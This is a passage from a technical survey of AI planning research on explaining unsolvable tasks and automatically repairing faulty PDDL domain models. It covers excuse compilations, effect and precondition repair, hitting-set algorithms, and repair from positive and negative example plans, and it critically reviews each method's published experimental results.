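The results cover time and cost, but not whether the excuses restored what the researchers had deleted. The results show that the method could find small changes that made these tasks solvable, which is a weaker result than finding the actual error.

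Random deletions rarely produce cyclic excuses, so the researchers also designed larger versions of the Keys task. The rooms form a one-way ring with locked doors, and the key to the first door is in the last room. Giving the robot the first key or unlocking the first door is enough to make the task solvable, however many rooms there are. With 12 rooms, the optimal search took 1,175.23 seconds to find an excuse with a cost of 1, while the fast search took 72.65 seconds and returned one with a cost of 2. With 13 or more rooms, the optimal search ran out of time.

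Göbelbecker and colleagues concluded that planning time "scales well with the size of the cycle", which seems generous. Between 4 and 11 rooms, each additional room more than doubled the time of the optimal search. The fast search took 821.82 seconds for 16 rooms, over eleven times as long as for 12. These figures are from 2010. Newer computers and planners would be faster, but the time might still grow as steeply.

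### Later methods

Few researchers have continued this line of work. In their 2026 survey, Pozanco and colleagues cite only two works that make a task solvable by changing its initial state, and one is the 2010 paper. However, several later methods use closely related techniques.

Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues describe a robot called Dora in *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*. Dora had to find a magazine in an office building without a map. Its planner could assume, for example, that an unexplored opening led to a meeting room and that the room contained a magazine. As in the excuse compilation, all assumptions had to come before the first physical action, and a fixed number of "virtual objects" represented undiscovered rooms and things. But each assumption had a probability instead of a uniform cost. In one plan, the meeting room had a probability of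 0.30 and the magazine 0.8, which gave the plan about a 24% chance of success.

Probabilities would also help with the hospital task, since a forgotten door is much more likely than a missing wall. The researchers estimated most of their probabilities from a database of household knowledge and from web searches, and set the one for magazines in meeting rooms by hand.

When a search failed, Dora used the same technique to explain why. The planner could choose new assumptions, but then had to repeat Dora's actions and arrive at what Dora had observed. These explanations differ from excuses, which describe how the robot could have succeeded.

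Hanheide and colleagues report explanations for nine of ten failed searches, but their detailed results contain only eight, because in one of the nine Dora wrongly believed it had found the magazine. Six of the eight took less than half a second, and the slowest took 76 seconds. At least one was plausible but wrong. The explanation was that someone had put the magazine in a container in the meeting room, but it was in an office that Dora had failed to enter because of a perception error. Dora could check some explanations by asking a person, and it seems sensible to check excuses this way too.

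Another approach removes variables from the task instead of changing their values. Welt, Lodemann and colleagues do this in *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems*. They look for the smallest set of non-goal variables whose deletion from the initial state and from all preconditions and effects makes the task solvable. In the hospital, deleting the variable for the corridor's closure has the same effect as opening the corridor. The two approaches differ for the steriliser. No single door position allows the robot both to load and to run the machine, but deleting the variable for the door's position removes both conditions. The deleted variable also points to the part of the model where the missing actions belong.

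The simplest way to find the smallest set is to try each variable alone, then every pair, and so on. Welt and colleagues' algorithm skips many of these combinations by learning from failed attempts. If deleting a set H is not enough, any set that works must contain at least one variable outside H. The algorithm collects these requirements and next tries a smallest set that satisfies all of them, known as a hitting set. On altered tasks from a 2016 competition on unsolvable planning, it was consistently faster than trying all combinations when the answer contained a medium or large number of variables, and about as fast when it contained few. Each failed attempt still requires the planner to prove that no plan exists, and most planners are much better at finding plans than at ruling them out.

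Planners may also no longer need a fixed number of spare objects. Pozanco and colleagues describe a 2024 extension of PDDL in which actions can create and remove objects during planning, and suggest using it to explore new initial states. With this extension, however, no algorithm can detect every unsolvable task, so a search for an excuse might run forever without establishing that none exists.

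## How can faulty actions be repaired without an example plan?

A change to the initial state cannot correct an action that goes wrong every time the robot uses it. Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects* with Barman, a test domain in which a robot mixes drinks. Filling a shot glass leaves it dirty, and the action clean-shot should make it clean again. If the modeller forgets that effect, a task that needs the same glass twice has no plan. Declaring the glass clean at the start does not help, because the first drink makes it dirty. Adding a spare glass to the initial state could perhaps help, but a task with more drinks would need another one.

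Gragera and colleagues look for missing effects using only the domain model and one unsolvable task, whereas earlier work on faulty actions usually needed more, often a plan from the user that should have worked. They assume that the actions have the right parameters and preconditions and that only effects are missing. A repair can make any action add or delete more facts, but only facts about objects the action already mentions. For example, the parameters of clean-shot are a glass, a drink and two hands, so a repair could add the effect "this glass is clean" but not an effect on some other glass.

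The same kind of edit can sometimes get around a precondition that should not be there. If another action gains an effect that satisfies the precondition, the plan can go ahead, but the precondition is still in the model.

### Repairing actions during the search

The method is a compilation, like the one for excuses, and again the planner looks for the repair and the plan together. The excuse compilation puts all changes before the first ordinary action. A missing effect has to appear wherever the action does, so Gragera and colleagues place the repairs between the actions of the plan. They also turn the names of actions and predicates into objects, which lets the planner combine any action with any predicate. In Barman, the first use of clean-shot goes like this:

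1. The planner applies clean-shot to a glass. The compiled task marks clean-shot as the current action and records the objects involved. No other ordinary action can follow until this one closes.
2. The planner attaches the predicate "clean" to clean-shot as a new effect.
3. It makes the fact "this glass is clean" true.
4. It closes clean-shot and goes on to the next action.

An action that needs no repair goes straight from the first step to the last. When clean-shot occurs again in the plan, the planner skips the second step but repeats the third, so the new effect appears again.

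Without further rules, the planner could give an action an effect when convenient and omit it otherwise. The compilation therefore prevents the planner from repairing an action that it has already used and closed without a repair. A repaired action also cannot close until the planner has applied a new effect.

*PDDL Domain Repair* (2023), a short paper by the same group about a tool based on this method, includes a complete example from Blocksworld, where a robot hand stacks blocks. The model has lost three effects. Picking a block up from the table and lifting it off another block no longer put it in the hand, and stacking one block on another no longer leaves it there. In the resulting plan, the robot lifts two blocks off others and stacks blocks twice, and the planner adds each action's missing effect only the first time the action is used. The tool then hides the plan and shows the user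 the three missing effects as suggested repairs.

Gragera and colleagues prove that the compiled task always has a solution, assuming that restoring missing effects would make the original task solvable. This assumption would fail if the hospital model had no inspect action. The robot could then do nothing in the lobby, so the planner would have no action to add an effect to, and the compiled task would have no solution either.

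They also prove that any solution gives a repair that makes the original task solvable. But the compiled task is slightly looser than an ordinary domain model. It records which predicate the planner has attached to an action, but not which of the action's parameters the effect applies to. A new effect of move(x, y) could therefore close room x on one occasion and room y on another, which no single effect can do. If an action has two new effects, applying one is enough to close the action. They don't discuss these cases in the proof, so it seems sensible to check the repaired model with an ordinary planner.

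### How costs guide the repair

Many edits make a task solvable, and most of them are wrong. The easiest is to give some action the goal as an effect. Gragera and colleagues discourage this and other unlikely repairs by assigning costs, which they chose by experiment and kept the same for all domains:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attach a first new effect to an action | 30 |
| The same, if the action already deletes facts with that predicate | 50 |
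| Attach a further new effect to the same action | 250 |
| The same, if the action already deletes facts with that predicate | 450 |
| Use a new effect to make a goal fact true | 150 |
| Close a repaired action | 5 |
| Use a new effect to delete a fact | extra, value not stated |

An effect that contradicts an existing one is often a mistake. For example, filling a glass makes it dirty, so it should not also make it clean. But an action that moves an object has to delete the old position and add a new one, so these repairs are allowed at a higher cost. Adding further effects to the same action also costs more, which keeps the planner from putting all the missing effects into one action. The paper's general description says that a first effect using an already deleted predicate costs more than an ordinary second effect, but the listed costs are 50 for the former and 250 for the latter.

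Deleting facts carries an extra penalty because it can remove an obstacle that the plan should go around. If a path is blocked, Gragera and colleagues would rather the planner look for another path than give an action the effect of clearing it.

In Barman, repairing clean-shot and using it twice costs 30 + 5 + 5 = 40. Adding the finished cocktail directly costs at least 30 + 150 + 5 = 185, so the planner prefers the correct repair. With the same values, the Blocksworld plan would cost 415: 90 for three new effects, 25 for closing a repaired action five times, and 300 because the new effect of stacking makes two goal facts true. The 300 is unavoidable because stacking is the action that should have achieved the goal.

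The costs work less well in the hospital task. The robot's only possible first action is to inspect the corridor from the lobby. The lowest-cost solution is:

```
inspect(lobby, corridor)
   attach "at" to inspect            30
   make at(corridor) true             0
   close inspect                      5
move(corridor, ward)
   close move                         0
                              total  35
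```

No repair can cost less than 35, since every repair needs at least one new effect and has to close the repaired action. In this repair, inspecting a room also puts the robot there. The robot is then in the lobby and the corridor at once, and ends up in both the lobby and the ward. Giving inspect the effect of opening the corridor would make more sense, but it costs 35 plus the penalty for deleting closed(corridor). The penalty is meant to keep the planner from bypassing obstacles, but here the robot gets into the closed corridor anyway.

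The costs can also favour a wrong repair over the correct one. If a modeller forgot two effects of the same action, restoring both costs 280 before any other charges, while adding two wrong effects to two different actions would cost only 60.

### Did the method find the missing effects?

Gragera and colleagues also checked whether their repairs restored what they had deleted from the model, which the 2010 experiments had not done for excuses. They generated ten tasks for each of seven domains from planning competitions and deleted one to four random effects, making sure each deletion made the task unsolvable. This gave 278 tasks, two fewer than planned because Blocksworld did not always have enough effects to delete. As in 2010, they compared an optimal search with a faster one and allowed 30 minutes per task.

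The optimal search solved 153 tasks, about half of them in less than three seconds. The fast search solved 249, two thirds of them in less than three seconds. The table shows the number of tasks each search solved and the average precision, which is the share of suggested effects that were correct. An effect counts as correct here if the right predicate is in the right action.

| Domain | Actions | Solved: optimal / fast | Precision, 1 deletion: optimal / fast | Precision, 4 deletions: optimal / fast |
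|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 3 | 21 / 26 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Blocksworld | 4 | 35 / 37 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.73 |
| Satellite | 5 | 22 / 40 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.91 |
| Childsnack | 6 | 7 / 39 | 1.00 / 0.73 | – / 0.46 |
| Goldminer | 7 | 40 / 40 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Rovers | 9 | 18 / 39 | 0.20 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.35 |
| Barman | 12 | 10 / 28 | 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.00 / 0.23 |

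The method did very well in Transport and Satellite and poorly in the three domains with the most actions. Gragera and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of possible repairs, which grows with the number of actions. In Barman, the domain they use to explain the method, the fast search solved nine of the ten tasks with a single missing effect, but on average only 28% of the effects it suggested were correct.

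The planner often picked the right predicate but attached it to the wrong action. In the only Barman task that the optimal search solved with four deletions, every predicate it chose was among the deleted ones, but none was in the right action. The optimal search solved at least one task in 27 combinations of domain and number of deletions, and its average precision was above 0.75 in 16 of them. This rises to 23 if the right predicate in any action counts as correct. For the fast search, the corresponding figures are 9 and 19 of 28. Such a suggestion can still help a modeller, who may realise that some action should make the glass clean and see which one.

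Gragera and colleagues conclude that the optimal search gives more precise repairs. They may be right, but each search's average covers only the tasks it solved, and the optimal search probably solved the easier ones. In Rovers with one deletion, the optimal search's average of 0.20 comes from five tasks, and the fast search's 0.60 comes from ten. Gragera and colleagues also point out that the lowest-cost repair is not necessarily the correct one.

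Goldminer shows this most clearly, since both searches solved every task but their repairs were mostly wrong. Each Goldminer task has one goal, a fact with no arguments, so any action can add it. The random deletions usually removed the effect that achieves this goal. The penalty for adding goal facts can't help then, because it applies to the correct repair too. Adding the goal to any action has a cost of 185, whether or not it is the right action. Once the goal is true, the task is also solved without repairing whatever else is missing.

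In a separate test on the Tidybot domain, where some facts must become false before the robot can reach its goals, the planner tended to delete facts only when it had no alternative. Otherwise it added positive effects, which the penalty favors. The method cannot repair a missing negative effect that only makes the model too permissive, because the task still has a plan.

### Using more tasks, observations or names

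A repair that fits one task may be too narrow for others. If the action for cleaning a cocktail shaker had also lost its effect, a repair based on a task that needs only glasses would leave that fault in place. In *One Repair to Rule Them All*, Gragera and Muise (2024) find a repair for each task in a collection, then search for a single repaired domain model that makes all the tasks solvable. Their algorithm is "anytime", meaning a user can stop it early and still get an answer. They also measure how much effort it takes to reach the correct repair.

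More tasks help find effects that one task does not need, but they are less useful for rejecting effects that add too much. The hospital repair that puts the robot in every room it inspects would pass any number of hospital tasks, because no action requires the robot to be absent from a room and so an extra position never blocks a plan.

Observations can expose this kind of error. Suppose someone has seen the robot go from the lobby to the corridor. This fits a repair in which the inspection opens the corridor, but not one in which the inspection moves the robot, because the corridor would still be closed and the observed move would be impossible. Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues (2025), in *On the Gains from Using Action Observations in Domain Repair*, extended the compilation to accept any number of observed actions, so the user does not have to supply a whole plan. They report that the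 observations improved the repairs and that the method generally performed well against earlier repair and learning methods.

The names in the domain model are another source of information. A person who reads "clean-shot" can guess that it should make something clean, but a planner treats the name as an arbitrary label, so the compilation would work the same if the modeller replaced every name with a number. In one of their set-ups, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher gave language models a flawed domain without any task or plan. They prompted the models to infer from the names what each action should do, and then to suggest single edits with a reason for each. These edits can change preconditions as well as effects. But the suggestions are based on what actions with these names usually do, which may differ from what they do in a particular hospital or bar.

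### Finding faulty preconditions

The Madrid compilation does not change preconditions. *Fixing PDDL Domains Using Delta Debugging* describes a method for finding faulty preconditions from a domain and one or more tasks, also without an example plan. Delta debugging is a software testing technique in which a program tests variations of faulty code to narrow down the cause of a failure. Here the code is the domain model, and each test is a run of the planner. In experiments with errors added to competition domains, the debugger identified the mistake in most cases and consistently outperformed brute-force search.

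Welt and colleagues remove whole variables from the task, which takes away preconditions too. They illustrate their method with a task that has five variables, x, y, z, p and q, each of which can be 0 or 1. At the start x is 1 and the others are 0, and the goal is for p and q both to be 1. There are two actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | x = 1, y = 1 | z = 1, p = 1 |
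| a₂ | z = 1 | p = 0, q = 1 |

Neither action is possible at first because y and z are both 0. No action changes y, so a₁ never becomes possible. Neither does a₂, because it requires z to be 1 and only a₁ can set it. Removing the precondition y from a₁ leaves x as its only precondition. The plan is then a₁, a₂, a₁, where the second a₁ restores the value of p that a₂ undid.

The algorithm has to find that y is the variable to remove. It cannot remove p or q because they belong to the goal, so it has three candidates. It first removes all three to check whether removing variables can make the task solvable. Removing a variable never makes a solvable task unsolvable, so if removing all three did not work, removing fewer would not either. Here the task becomes solvable because both actions lose their preconditions.

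The algorithm then tries one hitting set after another. When a set fails, the algorithm first adds variables to it for as long as the task remains unsolvable. This leaves fewer variables outside the set, so the new requirement is stricter.

| Round | Requirements so far | Removed | Plan? | Enlarged to | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | nothing | no | x | y or z |
| 2 | y or z | z | no | x and z | y |
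| 3 | y or z; y | y | yes | – | – |

In the first round, removing x alone leaves the task unsolvable, but removing x and y makes it solvable. The algorithm therefore stops at x, which means the answer must include y or z. In the second round it could pick y and finish at once, but Welt and colleagues assume that it picks z. Removing z fails because a₁ still needs y. Removing x as well does not help, so y is the only possibility left.

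The answer in the last round is always a smallest possible set that works. Any set that works must meet every requirement, including those found so far, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest set that meets just those. The algorithm can therefore stop before it has found every requirement.

In an example this small, trying x, y and z one at a time would be faster. It would find the answer on the second attempt, while the algorithm calls the planner eight times. The algorithm would need fewer calls if it did not stop enlarging the set at the first variable that makes the task solvable. In the first round, it could skip y and try z next, which would immediately give it the requirement "y". Welt and colleagues see this step as the part of the algorithm with the most room for improvement.

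The hitting-set algorithm has an advantage when many variables must be removed. If the smallest solution removes 11 of 20 candidates, trying combinations in order of size means ruling out more than 600,000 smaller sets first. In the tests, trying all combinations stopped producing results at around 12 variables, while the hitting-set algorithm continued well beyond that.

Welt and colleagues adapted their test tasks from those of the 2016 competition to control how many variables an answer would need. They gave each method 2,000 seconds per task. Their results by domain add up to 388 tasks, of which the hitting-set algorithm solved 329 and trying all combinations solved 50. The text gives the total as 475 and does not explain the difference. If neither method solved the other 87 tasks, the hitting-set algorithm's success rate would be 69% instead of 85%, but it would still lead by the same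 number of tasks.

The largest gap was in the sliding-tile puzzles, where the hitting-set algorithm solved 57 of 58 tasks with an average of 93 planner calls, while trying all combinations solved none. Trying all combinations appears faster on average in two domains, but it solved fewer tasks in both. In Bag-gripper, it averaged 376 seconds against the hitting-set algorithm's 641, but it solved only one task, while the hitting-set algorithm solved 16. In Over-nomystery, it averaged 183 seconds against 271, but it solved 10 tasks against 18, and the answers to those 10 were smaller on average.

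In the sliding-tile puzzles, the answers removed 11 of 20 variables on average. We can learn little about the original task from a model that has lost more than half its variables, even if no smaller change would have worked. Welt and colleagues chose these sizes to test the algorithm's speed. They note that the competition tasks do not necessarily resemble the errors people make, and that they know of no collection of real modelling errors for testing such methods.

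### What removing a variable does to the other actions

Removing a variable changes every action that uses it, and an action left with no effects disappears. In the five-variable example, y occurs in only one precondition, so removing it does little damage and is the same as deleting that precondition.

Most variables have more than one use. Suppose a variable records whether the hospital robot is carrying a meal. Picking up a meal sets it to true, and delivering one requires it to be true. The modeller has also mistakenly required it to be false for the robot to open a door. Removing the variable lets the robot open doors while carrying a meal, but it also lets the robot deliver meals it never picked up. The right correction is to delete only the mistaken precondition from the door-opening action.

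The method works on the grounded model, so its changes are otherwise narrower than edits to an action schema. For example, removing the variable for the corridor's closure leaves the condition in place for all other rooms.

Welt and colleagues acknowledge that methods that use an example plan can propose more precise edits. They suggest weighting each variable so that the algorithm would avoid removing important ones. Even goal variables could become candidates for removal if their weights were high enough that the algorithm chose them only when nothing else worked. In the meal example, even the crude answer would point the modeller to the right variable, and the modeller could then check the few actions that use it.

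### Adding whole actions and missing steps

Sometimes the model lacks an action, and no existing action is at fault. *On the revision of planning tasks* (Herzig, Menezes and colleagues, 2014) shows how to treat adding an action as a change to the initial state. This partly answers a question that Nebel and Göbelbecker raised at the end of their 2015 talk, when they asked for a reasonable definition of an excuse that changes the actions.

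They assume a list of all actions that the model might contain, some of which are currently available. Each action a gets an extra precondition u_a, a new fact that means "a is usable" and that no action can change. Initially, u_a is true for the available actions and false for the others. Making an action available then means changing one static fact, so the smallest set of such changes gives the smallest set of actions to add. For the hospital, the list could include an action for opening rooms, and the excuse would be "if the robot were able to open rooms".

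The method can only propose a missing action that someone has already put on the list, so if nothing on the list helps, the task remains unsolvable. The list could also be used for repairs if it included edited versions of the existing actions. The two schemas of the hospital model allow 80 single edits, each of which would require an additional schema, and pairs of edits would require thousands more. The faulty version of an action would also remain available alongside the corrected one unless another rule excluded it.

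Herzig and colleagues mainly wanted to describe such changes in logic. They use a dynamic logic, which can express what is true after a program has run. The programs consist of simple instructions that make a fact true or false. A planning action becomes a short program that tests the action's preconditions and then carries out its effects. One formula can express that some sequence of actions leads to the goal, and the task is solvable if that formula is true in the initial state.

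In their example, a robot is outside a locked room and the key is inside. The robot can open the door only if it is on the same side as the key. Repairing the initial state means finding the states that make the formula true and differ from the original in the fewest facts. If the robot's position cannot be changed, two states are equally close, one with the door open and one with the key outside. Changing the goal works similarly, by finding the states closest to what the user asked for among those the robot can reach.

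In hierarchical planning, a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones using recipes called methods, and one of these may be faulty. For example, a modeller might write a method for delivering medicine that consists of going to the pharmacy, going to the ward and handing the medicine over, but forget the step of picking it up. *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (Xiao, Wan and colleagues, 2020) lets the planner insert missing steps, then adds those steps to the methods.

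It is hard to tell which method an inserted step belongs to, since picking up the medicine could also be part of a more general method for going to the pharmacy. Xiao and colleagues therefore rank the methods by how likely they are to be incomplete and prefer to complete those at the top. They then look for the smallest sufficient set of changed methods. They found the approach effective, especially for solving new tasks not used in the repair. Lutalo and Bercher's later *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars* also addresses missing actions in hierarchical models, but requires the user to supply a plan that the repaired model must allow.

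## How do example plans guide a repair?

People who know a setting well can often write down a plan that should work. If the model rejects it, the point where the plan fails is a clue to the mistake. Lin and Bercher (2021) showed that this kind of repair is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) describes a method that is usually fast in practice.

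An example plan is like a test case in programming. The user supplies a domain model, a task and a positive plan, meaning one that must work in the repaired model. The method returns the smallest set of edits that makes the plan work. If the user finds an edit implausible, they can forbid it and run the method again. Bercher and colleagues report that their group has also built the method into a plug-in for Visual Studio Code, a code editor.

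### Atomic repairs

The method builds every repair from atomic repairs, the single edits to an action schema's preconditions or effects that Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher later asked language models to suggest. If an action fails because a fact is false when it should be true, three kinds of atomic repair can help:

- remove the precondition from the action
- make an earlier action add the fact
- stop an earlier action from deleting the fact

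If the fact is true when it should be false, the last two are reversed, so an earlier action has to delete the fact or stop adding it.

Lin and colleagues look for the repair with the fewest edits because making a single plan work is otherwise trivial. One could remove every precondition from the plan's actions and make the last action add the whole goal.

### From a failed action to a smallest repair

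The algorithm repeats four steps, starting with no edits:

1. Apply the current edits to the model and run the plan.
2. If every action is applicable and the goal is true at the end, return the edits.
3. Otherwise, take the first action that fails and one of its unmet preconditions. Go back through the plan and list every edit that could have satisfied it. Stop at the last action that made the precondition false, because it would undo anything achieved before it.
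4. Any repair must contain at least one edit from this list, which is called a conflict. Find a smallest hitting set for all the conflicts so far, and go back to the first step with those edits.

The published procedure is written only for preconditions, but it also covers the goal if we treat the goal as the precondition of a final action that no edit can change.

Lin and colleagues use the same principle as Welt and colleagues, and the result is a smallest repair for the same reason. However, their algorithm tests each set of changes by running a plan it already has, while Welt and colleagues need a planner for each test.

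The hospital model can show how this works. Suppose that inspecting a closed room reopens it, but the modeller left out this effect. The modeller also forgot that move puts the robot in the new room, so the robot leaves the old room and is then nowhere. A nurse has seen the robot reach the ward with this plan:

```
inspect(lobby, corridor)
move(lobby, corridor)
move(corridor, ward)
```

When several hitting sets are equally small, the algorithm can pick any of them. One possible run is:

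| Round | Edits applied | First failure | Edits that could solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The first move fails because the corridor is closed. | Remove "y is not closed" from move, or make inspect open y. |
| 2 | Make inspect open y. | The second move fails because the robot is not in the corridor. | Remove "the robot is in x" from move, make move put the robot in y, or make inspect put the robot in y. |
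| 3 | Make inspect open y, and remove "the robot is in x" from move. | At the end, the robot is not in the ward. | Make move put the robot in y. |
| 4 | Make inspect open y, and make move put the robot in y. | none | – |

Only one option remains in the third round because an edit to an action may use only that action's own parameters. The ward is not a parameter of the inspection or the first move, so no edit to either action can make it put the robot there.

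The algorithm found both missing effects, but partly by luck. In the last round, it could have removed "y is not closed" from move instead of making inspect open the room. That repair also has two edits and makes the plan work, but it lets the robot enter any closed room without an inspection.

In this example, an edit that helps one action never harms another, but it can when some preconditions require a fact to be false. Suppose a plan switches on a steriliser, loads it and runs it. Loading requires that the door not be shut, and running requires that it be shut. If the repair makes switching on the steriliser also shut the door, the steriliser can run but the robot can no longer load it. Lin and colleagues handle this with conditional conflicts, which the hitting set must satisfy only if the repair contains certain edits. Here, if the repair makes switching on the steriliser shut the door,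 it must also remove the precondition on loading.

### Why positive plans only loosen preconditions

A smallest repair that makes a set of positive plans work never adds a precondition. If a repair does add one, removing that edit leaves every plan working. Each plan still passes through the same states, since preconditions do not change the state, and every action that was applicable in those states still is. The repair without the edit is smaller, so the original was not a smallest one.

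Positive plans can therefore show that a precondition should be removed, but not that one is missing. If the hospital's modeller had forgotten the rule against entering closed rooms, every correct plan would still work in the model, so these plans could not reveal the mistake. The method can still make a model stricter by changing effects. For example, it may make an action delete a fact, which can block other plans that need that fact.

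### How well do positive plans work?

Lin and colleagues knew of no collection of flawed domains, so they made their own from 38 domains in the test suite of the planner Fast Downward. They selected 10%, 30% or 50% of each domain's action schemas and put one error into each selected schema, either an extra precondition, an extra effect or a missing effect. They did not test missing preconditions, which positive plans cannot reveal. They used the planner's solutions to the correct versions of the tasks as positive plans.

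One set of tests contained 5,460 pairs, each with a flawed domain and one plan. The method repaired the domain in all but one pair within half a second. In the other set, 243 flawed domains each came with several plans, and repairs took longer on average.

About 73% of the repairs in the first set and 76% in the second corrected one of the errors. The rest made the plans work in some other way. Lin and colleagues argue that such figures are a poor measure of modelling support, because in practice the modeller doesn't know what the errors are and can only decide which repairs seem right. But the figures still seem useful, because a modeller who accepts a plausible but wrong repair ends up with a wrong model.

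*A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) replaces the hitting sets with a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. Every possible edit has an on/off variable, which switches a precondition or effect on or off wherever the action occurs in the plan. The solver first checks whether the plan works with no edits, then allows one edit, then two, and so on, so the first solution it finds uses as few edits as possible.

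Both methods ran on 4,655 of the single-plan tests, with a limit of 60 seconds. The constraint solver repaired 4,648 and the older method 4,623. The constraint solver was slower in 88% of cases, though it usually needed less than a second. The older method's 32 timeouts are surprising given the original results. They may be partly due to the memory limit, which was 3.5 GB in the new experiments instead of 16 GB.

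### Adding plans that must fail

A model can also allow plans that do not work in reality. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) calls these negative plans and extends the method to exclude them.

The main motivation is robotics. Planners for robots often use a simple model that leaves out most of the geometry. Such a planner may produce a plan in which the robot picks up a cup that its arm cannot reach without hitting a shelf. A separate program, called a motion planner, then looks for a way to carry out each action and finds none for this one. The user therefore knows which action made the plan fail.

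The method needs this information. For each negative plan, the user states which action should fail, and in the repaired model it must be the first to do so. This is stricter than requiring the plan to fail somewhere, because all the earlier actions must still work. The algorithm can make the action fail in three ways:

- It can change an earlier action's effects so that one of the failing action's existing preconditions is no longer met.
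- It can give the failing action a new precondition that is not met at that point.
- It can give the failing action a new precondition that is met at that point, and also change an earlier action so that it no longer is.

The last option takes two edits, but a conflict is a list of single edits, so the algorithm lists only the new precondition. If the plan still works with that precondition added, it leads to another conflict in the next round.

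Suppose the hospital model is correct except that move is missing the precondition "y is not closed". The planner sends the robot straight from the lobby through the closed corridor to the ward. The user reports this as a negative plan whose first action should fail. No action comes before it that could change the state, so the repair must add a precondition to move. Ten preconditions would work, one for each fact that move can refer to. They include "y is not closed", "the robot has inspected y" and "x is closed".

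A positive plan can narrow down these ten preconditions. Suppose the robot starts in the lift and should be able to go directly to the ward. The first precondition allows this because the ward is not closed. The other nine block it because each requires something false, such as the robot having inspected the ward or the lift being closed. With one positive and one negative plan, the only smallest repair is the correct one.

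Negative plans can also settle the tie in the earlier example with two missing effects. The user could add a negative plan in which the robot enters the closed corridor without inspecting it. Lin and colleagues define negative plans as ones that work in the flawed model. This plan does not, but the same requirement, that it must fail after the repair, could still apply. A repair that removes "y is not closed" from move would then have to add another precondition to move. It would need at least three edits, so the smallest repair is the one that makes inspect open the room.

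Sometimes no repair can satisfy all the plans. For example, a robot may be able to carry an empty cup but not a full one. If the model has no predicate for whether a cup is full, the two cases are identical in the model, so the same plan would have to both work and fail. The method cannot add predicates to the model or parameters to actions. Lin and colleagues note that the algorithm never stops when there is no solution, so in practice it needs a time limit.

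### What did the negative plans add?

Lin and colleagues tested the extended method on 15 domains with random errors. They made 20% of each domain's action schemas too permissive, for example by deleting a precondition, and then made a random 20% too strict. Each domain had 1 to 62 positive plans and 2 to 120 negative plans. They ran the algorithm five times on each domain because it chooses at random between equally small repairs.

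They also created three flawed domains manually, two from versions of Blocksworld and one from Gripper, where a robot carries balls. They removed conditions that required the robot's hand to be empty or a block to have nothing on top of it. These conditions represented the geometric obstacles that a robot's model often leaves out.

The table compares the extended method with the 2023 method, which uses only the positive plans. Precision is the share of suggested edits that corrected an error, and recall is the share of errors corrected. The first row shows the published results averaged over the 15 domains.

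| Test | Precision: positive only / both | Recall: positive only / both |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.26 / 0.44 |
| Blocksworld, blocks need not be clear | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| Blocksworld, hand need not be empty | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.30 / 1.00 |
| Gripper, hand need not be free | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |

With random errors, negative plans clearly helped the method find more of the mistakes. Recall rose in 14 of the 15 domains and stayed the same in the other. The effect on precision is less clear. The paper's text reports higher precision in more than half of the domains, but its table shows an increase in five, a decrease in seven and no change in three.

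Lin and colleagues attribute the lower values to the random choice between repairs. The values may also be lower because an action can fail for many reasons, as the ten preconditions in the hospital example show. A negative plan may therefore require a new precondition but give little information about which one.

The advantage of negative plans is clearest in the handmade domains. In two of them, every correct plan still worked despite the errors, so the 2023 method had nothing to repair. The extended method's perfect scores are encouraging, but they come from only three small domains with errors that the researchers chose.

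Negative plans also slow the search because the algorithm has to consider new preconditions. The algorithm still repaired almost all the domains with random errors within 100 seconds, and many in less than 10.

### Plans that are not on the list

A repair only has to handle the listed positive and negative plans correctly, so even with a long list it may give unreasonable results for other plans. In the hospital example, the positive plan starting in the lift ruled out the precondition "the robot has inspected y". Without that plan, this precondition would have been an equally small repair, and it would have let the robot enter any closed room after inspecting it, even though inspections do not open rooms in that version of the model.

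The experiments also show that a list of example plans can miss many errors. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot found that 1,499 of their 4,655 flawed models, nearly a third, accepted the test plan without any repair. In Tidybot, one of the domains in the 2025 study, every edit the extended method suggested was correct, but the method found only 17% of the errors. The four positive and ten negative plans did not require it to correct the rest.

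A repair can also break plans that used to work. Bercher and colleagues warn that allowing one plan may exclude others in ways that are hard to predict. They suggest requirements that every plan of a model must meet, for example that no truck is ever in two places at once.

### Plans with blanks

Writing a complete plan can be tedious when a task has many objects. In *Repairing Planning Domains Based on Lifted Test Plans* (2025), Karimi Bavandpour, Lauer, Lin and Bercher let the user leave some objects unspecified. For example, a user could write "move from the lobby to some room, then from that room to the ward". The plan must be valid in the repaired model for at least one choice of the unspecified objects.

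As Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot describe it, the method fills in the plan from the beginning, one action at a time, and tracks the edits needed for the part it has completed. When it has a complete plan that reaches the goal, it turns the edits for particular objects into edits to the action schemas. One limitation is that it treats every blank as independent, even if the user gives two blanks the same name. In the example, "some room" could be the corridor in the first move and the lift in the second.

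The constraint solver needs no separate method for blanks, because each blank is just another variable. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot compared the approaches on 440 plans of up to 15 actions, with a limit of 900 seconds. For a fair comparison, they treated the blanks as independent too. The older method has a complete version and a faster one that may miss repairs.

| Share of objects left blank | Older method, complete | Older method, faster | Constraint solver |
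|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 275 | 288 | 440 |
| 66% | 197 | 287 | 440 |
| 100% | 102 | 202 | 437 |

These figures count solved cases and do not measure whether the repairs corrected the original errors. A plan with blanks is easier to write, but it rules out fewer wrong repairs. If every object is missing, the plan specifies little more than the actions and their order.

### Repairing hierarchical models from plans

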